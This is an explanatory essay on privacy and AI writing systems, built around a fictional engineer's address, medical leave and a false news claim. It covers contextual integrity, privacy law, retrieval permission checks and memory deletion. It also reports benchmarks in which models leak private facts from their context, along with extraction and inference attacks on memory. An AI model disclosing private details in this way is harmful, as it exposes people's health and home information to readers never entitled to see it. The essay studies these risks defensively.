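Each area of social life has norms about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms. These norms depend on people's roles, such as doctor, customer or voter, and sharing that breaks them is at first sight a violation of privacy. Tenants expect to show a landlord their finances, but they don't expect the landlord to show them to the neighbours. A description that leaves out any of these five details is ambiguous, so "her address is public" doesn't establish whether a particular use of the address is acceptable.

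For Ruiz's address, all five change between the register and the article:

| Parameter | Looking up the register | Reading the article |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The registry | Her employer |
| Recipient | Someone checking who owns a flat | Anyone interested in bridges, or in her |
| Subject | Ruiz as an owner | Ruiz as an engineer |
| Type of information | Who owns a particular property | Where a particular person lives |
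| Transmission principle | On request, to establish ownership | Unasked, to everyone, without her consent |

A new practice that breaks an established norm may still be better than the old one. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the established norm, then compares how the old and new flows of information affect the interests of the people involved, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality, for example, helps protect health, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's. But the same purpose can count against a patient's wishes when doctors need to report an infectious disease to the health authorities.

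Readers of a page about bridges gain nothing from Ruiz's home address, and publishing it may bring her unwelcome visitors. A register protects buyers from people who sell what they don't own. Publishing owners' home addresses elsewhere doesn't serve that purpose, and may undermine it if owners start buying through companies to keep their names out of the register. So the office should cut the sentence that gives her address. The article can keep her new job title, which the firm announced to this same audience.

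### Practical obscurity

American law uses the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that comes from information being hard to find. The case behind it began when a CBS reporter and a press organisation asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI keeps "rap sheets", which summarise a person's arrests, charges and convictions, and it then held them on more than 24 million people. It released the data on three of the Medicos after they died, but refused to confirm or deny that it had anything on non-financial crimes by the fourth, Charles.

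An appeals court held that Charles Medico had very little privacy left to protect, since arrests and convictions are public events. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), accepting that the records had what the government called "practical obscurity". The justices saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a summary on one computer. They reasoned that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the summary if it had been freely available. They also noted that 47 states restricted access to such summaries, even though the individual events were on public record.

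The Court also considered the passage of time. A computer keeps facts that people would otherwise have forgotten, and the FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80. In an earlier case, the justices had recognised that a former air force cadet could have a privacy interest in an old punishment even though the academy had once posted it on its noticeboards.

The decision's legal effect is narrower than its language might suggest. It lets an agency withhold records under one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, but it doesn't entitle anyone to stop writers from publishing facts they have already found. The Court cited its 1975 ruling that a state may not punish a broadcaster for naming a dead rape victim whose name was in public records.

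The idea still helps in judging what a writing system does. If finding Ruiz's flat takes an afternoon, a determined stalker will do it, but someone with a passing grudge probably won't. A model with a search tool can do the same work in seconds, as ChatGPT apparently did with the old PDF that contained Novak's address. Once the address is on the firm's website under her name, nobody has to hunt for it.

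### What facts reveal in combination

The U.S. Supreme Court also recognised that a compilation can affect privacy more than its separate parts do. Nissenbaum illustrates this with a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person whose confession he ever heard had committed a murder. Later, another guest greets the priest warmly and says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but anyone who heard both knows who it is.

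Suppose the newspaper profile says Ruiz lives alone, the firm's news page says she will spend the first week of December at a site in Portugal, and the register gives her address. A burglar who reads an article combining all three will learn which flat will be empty and when. None of the sources reveals this on its own. Checking the article one sentence at a time won't catch the problem, so someone has to read it as a whole and ask what a stranger could do with it.

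Companies combine facts in this way on an enormous scale, and much of the data was never secret. *SB 435* (2026), from California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, relies on a passage in which the law professor Daniel Solove counts more than 4,000 data brokers with files on 98% of the people in the United States. One broker, Acxiom, has more than 10,000 kinds of data on over 2.5 billion people.

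### Public pages as training data

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". This is a reply to developers of language models, who have often defended their training data by saying that it came from the public web. The paper describes a software developer who posted his name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub so that people could contact him about his work. Researchers later extracted those details from a language model. The details were already public, but their purpose was clear on GitHub, and the model could produce them without that context.

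Other pages are public against the wishes of the people they concern. Someone may have leaked an email, published a private conversation, or posted an enemy's address to encourage harassment. People also make their own posts public by accident. A model can therefore memorise information that its subject never meant to make public.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text explicitly intended for public use. Their account of the problem is more convincing than this solution. The GitHub developer did intend his details to be public, but for a particular purpose. A newspaper that exposes a minister's bribes intends its report for everyone, but the minister doesn't want anyone to read it. A rule based on intention has to specify whose intention counts, and neither the author's nor the subject's gives the right answer every time.

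The five parameters don't fully capture training either. A company may copy a page for a search engine, which sends readers to the original, or to train a model, which may repeat the page's contents without sending readers there. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information are the same in both cases, but the use is different. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add a parameter for use, and in 2019 she was increasingly persuaded that the theory might need one.

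### The case for repeating what is public

Whether an address is private depends on social norms. Novak recalls that every American city once distributed a book with the names, addresses and phone numbers of nearly everyone who lived there, and that people considered this extremely normal. He calls privacy "a social construct", and this history supports him. If norms can change that much within a few decades, a writer may reasonably doubt whether today's norm deserves so much respect.

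Nissenbaum can accept all of this, since she ties privacy to norms and not to kinds of fact. The phone book also shared information differently from a web page. It went to the residents of one city and gave each person a line, with no photograph or career history, and people could usually have their entry left out. A web page lacks those limits, so the norm that covered the phone book doesn't automatically apply to it. The harder objection is that established norms may simply suit the powerful. Nissenbaum concedes that critics could call her trust in these norms naive, and hopes that her comparison of interests and values will expose the bad ones.

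Journalism and biography depend on records that their subjects might prefer to keep hidden. Suppose Ruiz advised the city on where to build a bridge, and a reporter finds in the register that she owns a flat whose value doubled because of the bridge. The reporter should publish that, and contextual integrity supports doing so, because journalism exists partly to expose conflicts of interest and her ownership of the flat is evidence of one. Readers need to know roughly where the flat is, but not its door number.

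A more serious complaint is that the theory of contextual integrity is too vague to apply. Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* cites the sociologist James Rule, who argued that conscientious analysts could apply it to the same facts and reach different conclusions. Anyone with something to hide can use a vague norm to suppress true and useful information by calling its publication "inappropriate". A cautious writing system following such a norm may leave out a surgeon's malpractice record as well as her home address.

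Diamantis fears nearly the opposite, expecting that if judges adopted the theory, companies with good lawyers would use its flexibility to justify collecting more data. A search company, for instance, might argue that sharing people's search histories helps those people with their research. Both fears arise because the theory has no rule for how much weight each consideration should get.

Some evidence suggests that Nissenbaum's five parameters describe people's real expectations about privacy. US privacy rules for health and financial information specify all five, and all five affected people's judgements in two large survey experiments. This evidence doesn't resolve Rule's doubt that analysts will agree on what to do when considerations conflict. The theory seems most useful for finding out what has changed between a source and an article. It gives a clear answer about Ruiz's address because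 every consideration supports the same conclusion, but editors can't generally expect such clear answers.

### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have mostly preferred categories to a weighing of contexts. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people rights over the personal information that businesses hold, including rights to have it deleted and to stop its sale. "Publicly available" information is exempt from these rights, and the state has changed the meaning of that phrase several times. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out the versions. The last column of the table imagines that Ruiz lives in California and that a business took her address from a county register:

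| Version | What counts as publicly available | Her address |
|---|---|---|
| Original act, 2018 | Government records, unless the business uses them for a purpose incompatible with the one they serve | Probably protected |
| Amendment, 2019 | Government records, whatever the use | Exempt |
| Ballot measure, 2020 | Also what a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public, and what someone she told has made available, unless she restricted the audience | Exempt |
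| SB 435, as proposed in June 2026 | Government records, and what the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public | Exempt |

The original version was close to contextual integrity, because it depended on whether the new use fitted the purpose of the record. The legislature removed that condition after a year. SB 435 would not restore it, so the bill would not affect an address taken from a register.

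The dispute over SB 435 is mainly about information that someone else passes on. Consumer Reports, which supports the bill, argues that under the 2020 wording almost anything a person tells one company could count as public unless she expressly forbids the company to share it. A coalition of business groups gives the opposing example of an engineer or doctor who provides her details to a professional association for its public directory. Without the 2020 wording, they say, those details could lose their public status even though she agreed to publication. Both examples are plausible but differ in the terms on which the person shared the information, which suggests that the category is too coarse.

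The coalition also appeals to free speech and argues that information must remain available once it is lawfully public. This argument is stronger against a ban on publication than against a right to opt out of the sale of one's data. The committee answers that a right to know what the government does isn't a right to "monetize personal information".

Other states have similar exemptions. Virginia's 2021 privacy act, for example, excludes publicly available information in much the same words as California's 2020 measure.

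The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes a different approach, and it applies to Ruiz because she lives and works in Spain. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with no exception for information that is already public. Article 14 even requires organisations that get a person's data from elsewhere to tell them, with some exceptions, whether it came from publicly accessible sources. Ruiz's firm therefore needs a legal ground for printing her address, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that her own interests don't override, and it would struggle to find one.

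Whether information is already public still matters under the GDPR, but as one consideration among several. The regulation generally forbids the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, but makes an exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". It also requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism.

A Finnish company published tax data on about 1.2 million people, all from records that Finnish law makes public. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's predecessor covered the data even though others had already published it, and left the Finnish courts to decide whether the company was doing journalism. Finland later banned publication on that scale, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2017. Much as in the rap sheet case, the objection was to releasing the records in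 bulk. Journalists could still look up and report an individual politician's income.

### Four hard cases

Suppose Ruiz wrote about her divorce on a blog in 2009 and deleted the page in 2012, but a web archive kept a copy. Readers can still find the page, so the first premise of the argument from publicity is true. But the deletion suggests she no longer wanted to share it freely, and there is no reason to ignore that when writing the article. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model trained on the page before she deleted it would become another, unplanned archive. Deletion alone doesn't settle whether information should stay private, though. If her firm had deleted a page promising that a bridge would last a century, and the bridge then collapsed, the public would need the archived copy.

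Information in a leaked document can also remain private after the document has been widely copied. Brown and colleagues describe an email in the Enron archive in which an employee gave his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange her insurance. Thousands of researchers have since downloaded the archive without her consent. The archive also contains evidence about a famous corporate fraud, which a writer can use without including her number. Similarly, if someone leaked a spreadsheet of salaries from Ruiz's firm, an article could report that the firm pays women less on average without printing what each woman earns.

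The number of people who know a fact is a poor guide to whether it is private. Brown and colleagues mention the more than 300 journalists who worked on the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for over a year before they published anything. People in a small town can keep a secret in the same way. Suppose everyone in the town where Ruiz grew up knows that a couple there adopted her, and nobody talks about it to outsiders. An ordinary reader can't find this out, so the argument that the fact is already public doesn't apply.

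A shared secret like this one is also hard to protect in training. Differential privacy is a method that limits how much any one person's text can change the trained model. If two collections of training data, $D$ and $D'$, differ in the texts of $k$ people, the method guarantees that

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is any set of models it might produce, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's text can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. If 500 residents have each mentioned the adoption in a closed online group, the factor is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which guarantees nothing. The actual leakage may be far smaller than this limit, but the guarantee is weakest where the most people share the secret.

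The strongest case for repeating what is on record is a public figure's old conviction. Judge Kenneth Starr, dissenting in the Medico case at the appeals court, contrasted the rap sheet of an "inconspicuously anonymous next-door neighbor" with that of a high official. If the minister who awards bridge contracts took a bribe twenty years ago, voters have good reason to know. A theft the minister committed at 18 is much less relevant, and if Ruiz had committed it, an article about her bridges should leave it out. The writer also has to check that the conviction belongs to the right person. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that even the FBI's rap sheets sometimes contained information about other people with similar names.

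## Private documents in the supplied context

The article mentions Ana Ruiz's medical leave because the model repeated what it had read in the uploaded personnel note. The model didn't have to remember or guess anything about her, so removing her from the training data or turning off the search tool would not have prevented the leak.

The sentence is also accurate, so it raises the draft's faithfulness score. In the ten-claim draft scored earlier, the firm's files supported eight claims, including the one about her leave, which made the draft 80% faithful. If an editor fixes the leak by cutting that claim, the files support seven of the remaining nine, and the score drops to 78%. An article consisting only of accurate statements from the personnel note would score 100%.

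Faithfulness scores behave like this because they compare the article with the documents without accounting for who will read it. The same sentence would be fine in a memo to the manager who approved the leave. As contextual integrity implies, a tester can detect the leak only by knowing who may receive each piece of information. The model often lacks this information too, because when someone drags a file into a chat, the model gets the text but usually not the list of people allowed to open the file.

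### Where systems check permission

Private text can enter the context in several ways, and in each it matters whether the system checks the permissions of the requester or of the people who will read the result.

An upload usually involves neither check. The press officer could open the personnel note, so she could upload it. Companies can add their own controls. Microsoft's Purview software, for example, lets them label sensitive files and stop Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from processing files with certain labels. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, sets up such a policy and lists uploads among the ways labelled content still leaks. The policy also doesn't protect files that nobody labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control for such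 files in one product, Cowork, and expects to release it in January 2027.

A company document store normally checks whether the person asking is allowed to see a document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. The system can tag every passage with its permissions and filter during the search, or keep restricted documents in a separate store. It can also search everything and remove forbidden passages before they reach the model, but according to the book this is not enough on its own, because if the filter fails once, a forbidden passage enters the context.

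These checks can work very well. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a test in which permission rules inside the database cut leakage between customers sharing a store from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The survey adds that this says nothing about what happens when the user is authorised. If Ruiz's HR manager asked for the article, the system would correctly let her retrieve the note, and the model could still put the leave on the website. (Deliberate attacks are a separate danger, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that checking a user's identity before retrieval is not enough to stop them.)

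When an assistant drafts an email, the text is meant for the recipient as well as the user. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, describe Alice using an assistant to answer a message from Bob. If the assistant searches with only Alice's permissions, its draft may contain something Bob isn't allowed to see. Bhatt and colleagues want systems to check the permissions of everyone involved before retrieving anything.

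A check that is in place can also fail. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although their companies had policies to prevent it. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reports that the emails were in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February, and according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, it hadn't disclosed how many organisations the bug affected. Because the emails were in users' own folders, these reports show that the label check failed, but not that anyone read another person's mail.

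Earlier conversations and saved memory are harder to separate by reader. An assistant may search old chats, or extract facts from them to add to later chats. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) finds that some products separate memory by user, agent or session, while some self-hosted assistants keep a single store and control only who may talk to the assistant. A tag with the user's name can't distinguish what she told the assistant privately from what she said in a group. Suppose Ruiz asks the firm's assistant for help with her sick-leave form and later, in a group chat with the press office, asks it for a short biography of herself. Both conversations are hers, so a filter based only on her name would let information about her illness into the group chat.

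### Tests of what models withhold

If no filter keeps private text out of the context, the model has to decide what to omit from its answer. Researchers began testing this in 2023 and 2024 with fairly simple cases. In one of those benchmarks, ConfAIde, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) point out in *CIMemories* that such tests typically contained one secret and little else, whereas real files mix information the reader needs with information they shouldn't see.

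*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 office scenarios in which an employee asks an AI agent to write to someone, such as a superior, a colleague or an outside partner. The agent searches simulated emails, chats and calendars, which contain four entries that it needs for the message and four that it should withhold. A second model then checks which entries the agent disclosed in the message.

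| Model and instruction | Messages with any sensitive entry | Needed entries included |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5, told to consider who is writing to whom | 22.1% | 84.9% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it also left out almost half of what the reader needed. Instructions reduced GPT-5's leaks only moderately and made it omit more useful material. GPT-5 leaked in 16.7% of messages to outsiders, compared with 36.0% of messages to superiors, which is mildly reassuring for a public article. However, its violation rate nearly doubled when the user listed relevant sources without first removing the sensitive ones. Ruiz's press office did roughly the same when it uploaded the whole folder.

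A larger model isn't necessarily safer. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones included more of the needed entries but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that smaller models sometimes don't leak a secret because they miss it in a long document.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested newer models on 265 scenarios in which a team has to make a decision, such as whom to assign to a job. In the simplest set-up, one agent has all the information and has to pick out the facts needed for the decision. Even when told to put privacy first, the agent passed on 19.3% of the facts that were inappropriate to share with GPT-6 Astra, 40.3% with Claude Fable 5.1 and 49.5% with Kimi K2.5.

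GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, compared with 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but weren't, and 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed. For example, with the last type, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. Similarly, a model given a personnel note with the date of Ruiz's return and the reason for her absence might pass on the reason when it needs only the date.

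These percentages don't translate directly into leaks per article, because Gupta and colleagues ran every scenario three times and counted a fact if it appeared in any run. They also examined the facts when the agent had gathered them but not yet written its final answer. Human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the judgements about what was appropriate, so some of the labels are disputable. The contrast between types of fact is more informative than the exact rates. It suggests that models are good at ignoring irrelevant secrets but poor at separating a useful fact from a private reason.

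How well a model completes tasks is a poor guide to how often it leaks private information. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate a computer. Among those that scored above 75% on task completion, the leakage rate, excluding refusals, ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Saved memory

Memory gives a model many more chances to disclose private information. Mireshghallah and colleagues created ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal details each, about subjects such as health, money and relationships. They put all of a person's details in the model's context and asked it to write messages for about 46 purposes, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The same detail could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another.

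They counted a detail as leaked if it ever appeared in a message where it didn't belong. With GPT-5, 0.1% of the details had leaked after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the model wrote each message five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because different drafts exposed different details. If a detail has probability $p$ of appearing in any one draft, its probability of appearing at least once in $n$ independent drafts is

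$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each draft has a 5% chance of exposing the detail ($p = 0.05$), the chance that at least one does is 23% for five drafts and 87% for 40. At that rate, a press office that publishes an article every week will probably expose the detail within a year.

The test may also undercount disclosures, because the model that judged the messages ignored hints and partial disclosures and counted a detail only when its entire value was stated explicitly. However, GPT-5 labelled what was appropriate, and people might disagree with some of its labels.

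Further training can raise or lower these rates. *It Takes Two* (2026) used this benchmark to test a small model before and after training it to respect context. After 48 tasks, the trained version had leaked fewer than 5% of the details, compared with about 26% for the original. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it add saved details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

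Software that selects memories for each task doesn't necessarily keep private details out of the answers. *HEAMS* (2026) compared several memory systems on 729 tasks. With three of them, Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG, the model disclosed 45.5% to 53.3% of the details it should have withheld, about the same as when everything was in the context (50.8%). A system restricted to recalling what the task needed reduced disclosure to 16.7%, but its answers covered only 57.5% of the permitted details, compared with 96.5% when everything was in the context. With no memory, 33.2% of the answers were helpful and leaked nothing, compared with at most 26.8% for Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG.

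Another way to limit exposure is to store summaries instead of the original messages. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tested this by planting a random code, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in each of 50 chat histories and trying to get the assistant to reveal it. When the system stored key facts instead of full messages, recovery of the codes fell from 83% to 20% on Gemma 3 12B and from 72% to 26% on GPT-4o mini. The assistants remembered useful information almost as well as before. Storing only one sentence per conversation lowered Gemma's recovery rate to 16%, but the assistant answered only 50% of questions about the user correctly, down from 56% with key facts.

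Summaries would probably protect Ruiz less than these figures suggest. A random code carries no meaning, so a program writing a summary is likely to leave it out. An instruction to keep key personal facts would make the program more likely to keep "was on medical leave".

Summaries also make deletion harder. When the researchers deleted only the original message, the assistant could still reveal the code from a summary in about 20% of cases. With GPT-4o mini, deleting the message was no better than deleting nothing (22% compared with 20%). When they rewrote the summaries from the cleaned messages, the rate was 10% to 11%. It fell to zero only when they removed the code from every layer of the memory or replaced it everywhere with a redaction mark.

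A memory that the assistant can no longer use may remain on disk. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which researchers stored three secrets in mem0, a widely used memory tool, and then deleted every matching memory. No active memory mentioned a secret afterwards, but all three were still in the tool's files, partly because its history database keeps deleted text by design. Someone with access to the server could read those files, but a reader of an article couldn't.

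### Filters, redaction and instructions

Filtering before retrieval is the strongest safeguard, because the model can't repeat a document it never received. Liu states the rule for saved memory as

$$V \subseteq A$$

Here $V$ is the set of people who will see the current conversation, and $A$ is the set of people who were present when the system recorded the fact. The system admits the fact only if everyone in $V$ is also in $A$. If it can't tell who is present, it admits only public facts. No forbidden fact entered the context in any of Liu's 79 invented scenarios. Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule itself. It isn't evidence of how the system would perform in a real company.

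The rule works for Ruiz's article only if $V$ contains the website's readers. The press release and the newspaper profile then pass because anyone can read them, and the personnel note fails. But the press officer is the only person in the chat with the model. If $V$ contains only her, and she has permission to read the note, the system will admit it, so someone has to tell the system that it is writing for the public.

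A strict filter also excludes harmless material. An internal project sheet might list the length of the bridge, which the firm would publish, alongside the salaries of the people who built it. Permissions usually apply to whole files, so the office has to do without the length or remove the salaries some other way.

Redaction removes the private passages and keeps the rest. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, violations fell substantially when the agent received a cleaned version of each fact and a warning about what was private. They call this an idealised condition, because somebody has to know in advance what to remove. Automatic tools that clean up the gathered facts cut GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate from 24.8% to 6%, but the share of needed facts also fell, from 97.0% to between 74.6% and 77.9%. Missing that many needed facts would be a serious loss in a hospital. It seems acceptable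 for a press article, because an editor can add missing facts before publication but can't undo a disclosure once people have read it.

Simpler redaction software looks for patterns such as identity numbers. Bhatt and colleagues object that this software can't detect whether a statement comes from a document the reader isn't allowed to see. It would catch Ruiz's social security number but probably miss her illness.

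The press office should include an instruction to withhold private information, since adding one takes almost no effort, but the results for GPT-5 and the newer models show that it can't rely on such instructions. In *CIMemories*, too, stricter instructions reduced leaks mainly by making the model disclose less of everything.

Sensitivity labels can at least warn the person who has to approve the article. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that, since July 2026, files generated by Copilot have inherited the strictest sensitivity label of the data used. If someone had labelled the personnel note, an article based on it would carry the same label. The label wouldn't show whether the article contains private information from the note, or which sentence contains it.

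### Checking the finished article against the private files

Before publication, the press office can compare the draft with the documents that readers shouldn't see. Suppose the personnel note reads: "Ana Ruiz, bridge team. Medical leave July and August 2026. Back 1 September, reduced hours." The simplest check flags any sentence that shares two consecutive words with the note, ignoring her name:

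| Sentence in a draft | Shared words | Reveals something private? |
|---|---|---|
| She came back in September from two months of medical leave. | "medical leave" | Yes |
| After a summer of poor health, Ruiz is at her desk again. | None | Yes |
| Ruiz leads the firm's bridge team. | "bridge team" | No |

The check catches the original sentence, misses the paraphrase and raises a false alarm about her job. Making it stricter doesn't help, because the paraphrase shares only one word with the note, her surname, and a rule that flagged the surname would flag most of the article.

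Comparing meanings works better:

1. Split the private file into separate facts: Ruiz belongs to the bridge team, she was on leave in July and August, the leave was medical, and she returned on reduced hours.
2. Cross out the facts that the firm has approved for publication, in this case her team.
3. For each remaining fact, ask whether someone who read the whole article could learn or infer it.
4. Remove or rewrite the sentences responsible, then check the new version.

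The phrase "a summer of poor health" now fails the check, because a reader can infer the medical leave from it. So do harmless-looking sentences that together reveal Ruiz's absence. A model can do the comparison, but it will make mistakes. The judge in *CI-Work* had a similar task and agreed with human annotators in 83% to 91% of cases. A person allowed to read the personnel files should therefore review the result. The list of flagged sentences is also private, since it shows which statements about her health are true.

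Even a careful reviewer can't catch every trace of a private document. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that infers from a model's output whether a particular memory was in its context. Some memories, such as a person's four days of leave from work, were easy to detect because the model repeated them. The attack also did better than chance on a memory the output never mentioned, presumably because the memory had influenced the writing in other ways. A model that has read about Ruiz's illness might call her "resilient", for example, and no editor would have a reason to cut the word. The press office can rule out this kind of influence only by keeping the personnel note out of the context.

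## Correcting and deleting information in a source and in the weights

The press office can keep a file from the model, but it can't remove information from the model's weights. Suppose a footbridge near Zaragoza collapsed in 2019 and Ana Ruiz helped investigate the collapse. A local news site wrongly reported that she had designed the bridge. Two other sites reworded the story, and all three pages ended up in the model's training data. Someone at the firm also saved the original story in the document store. Now a draft article repeats the false claim that Ruiz designed the bridge.

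The GDPR gives her a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, deleted. How much that helps depends on whether the claim is in a source or in the model's weights.

### Correcting, delisting and deleting documents

The news site can correct its page in a few minutes, and any system that fetches the page afterwards will read the right version. The two reworded pages still contain the mistake, and a web archive may too. The firm can delete its saved copy, but it also has to delete the passages and vectors that its retrieval system made from the file, and any summaries in saved memory, which can remain after the original is deleted.

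If a site refuses to correct its page, Ruiz can ask search engines to delist it. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who objected that searching his name brought up 1998 newspaper notices about the auction of his property for debts. Google had to remove the links from results for his name, while the newspaper kept the pages. Delisting would therefore hide the story from someone who searches for "Ana Ruiz", but not from a writing system that searches for footbridge collapses near Zaragoza.

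Even after these steps, the model can still recall the claim. The best thing the firm can do is put the corrected story in the context, since the models in Jeripity Venkata's tests nearly always followed a document that contradicted them. But other people who ask the same model about Ruiz won't have that document in their context.

### Removing or rewriting text before training

A developer can drop the three pages from the training data of its next model, but this doesn't change the current model, and it works only if the developer finds every version. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues cite one study in which removing duplicates greatly reduced extraction, and another in which approximate copies still led to memorisation. Even a correction that says "an earlier version stated that Ana Ruiz designed the bridge" puts her name next to the collapse again.

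The developer can also keep a text and change it. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (October 2026), Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, along with changes to the training procedure. They further trained two open models on 5,000 artificial patient records and 100 extra records. Each extra record contained a made-up medicine, such as "Mabsartinib", and appeared between 1 and 64 times.

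To measure memorisation, they gave the model a record up to the point where the made-up medicine came next. They then ranked the right name against 6,300 similar invented names by the probability the model gave each. The table shows how often the right name came first:

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the original records | 86% | 73% |
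| Scrubbing names, addresses and similar identifiers | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish (about a quarter of the tokens don't count in training) | 53% | 37% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5, told to replace rare details | 5% | 1% |
| Training with differential privacy | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing hardly helped because the filter removes identifiers, and a medicine isn't one. If the filter caught every name, though, the model learned the medicine without learning whose it was, which is some protection. In Ruiz's case, scrubbing would turn the story, along with every accurate story about her, into one about an unnamed engineer. A phrase like "the firm's head of bridge design" could still identify her.

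Rewriting with an instruction to replace rare details did much better, and only slightly reduced how well the model predicted unseen records. It works by making the record false. In one example, GPT-5.5 changed a patient's age from 29 to 42, gave her a new name, and replaced her heart bypass with a different procedure. That may be fine for a model that only needs to learn what patient records look like, but it would be a bad idea in a news archive, because the rewritten story might blame the collapse on another real engineer.

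A rewriter can also miss a detail. With Qwen, one medicine that appeared in 16 copies had a 0.5% chance of appearing in a single sample, while the next most likely medicine had a chance of about $10^{-11}$. The rewriter handles each copy separately, so repetition gives it more opportunities to fail. If it misses a detail in 1% of copies, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 copies keeps it.

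### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy leaves the records as they are and limits how much the model can learn from any one of them. The usual method, DP-SGD, changes the training step. For each example $i$ in a batch, the software computes the gradient $g_i$. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds up the results and mixes in random noise:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

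Here $B$ is the expected number of examples in a batch. Zhao and colleagues set $C$ to 1 and $B$ to 512. An unusual record with a gradient of length 5 then affects the update no more than one with a gradient of length 1, and the noise helps to hide the remaining effect.

This is the guarantee from the adoption example, with a small allowance $\delta$ added to the limit. With the study's main settings, $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, an outcome that has a one-in-a-million chance without a patient's record can have a chance of up to about 0.3% with it. That guarantee is weak, and it sets no useful limit for a record that appears 64 times, because the factor $e^8$ grows to $e^{512}$.

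The measured protection was far stronger than the promise. The chance that a model produced a made-up medicine in one sample stayed below $10^{-11}$ even after 64 copies, about the same as without further training. By comparison, Qwen trained on the original records produced a medicine it had seen once 16% of the time, and one it had seen 64 times 99% of the time. (The larger gpt-oss-20b needed more repetition. It went from about one sample in 37,000 for a single copy to 69% for 64.)

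Zhao and colleagues found that DP-SGD also substantially reduced the models' capabilities. They used only one random seed and a small amount of further training, so the results may not carry over to pre-training on trillions of tokens.

Differential privacy also applies equally to true and false claims. It might keep a model from learning that Ruiz designed the footbridge, but it would be just as likely to keep the model from learning that she investigated the collapse. The guarantee is much weaker when three pages contain the same mistake than when only one does.

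### Editing the weights

The current model has already been trained, so any fix has to work on its finished weights. The only certain fix is to retrain it without the three pages, but no developer will do that for one engineer. Editing methods try to get a similar result by changing the weights directly.

Ruzzetti and colleagues designed one for the email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses that their models leaked:

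1. Find a detail that the model reproduces when it gets the 200 tokens that precede the detail in the training data.
2. Choose a harmless replacement, such as "mail@domain.com".
3. Compute the final hidden state that would make the replacement most likely.
4. Estimate how much each layer contributed to the original output, and divide the required change among the layers accordingly.
5. Adjust one matrix of weights in every layer.

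The adjustment treats this matrix as if it stored pairs of keys and values. A key is the pattern of activity that a text produces, and its value is what the layer adds to the hidden state in response. The change to the matrix is

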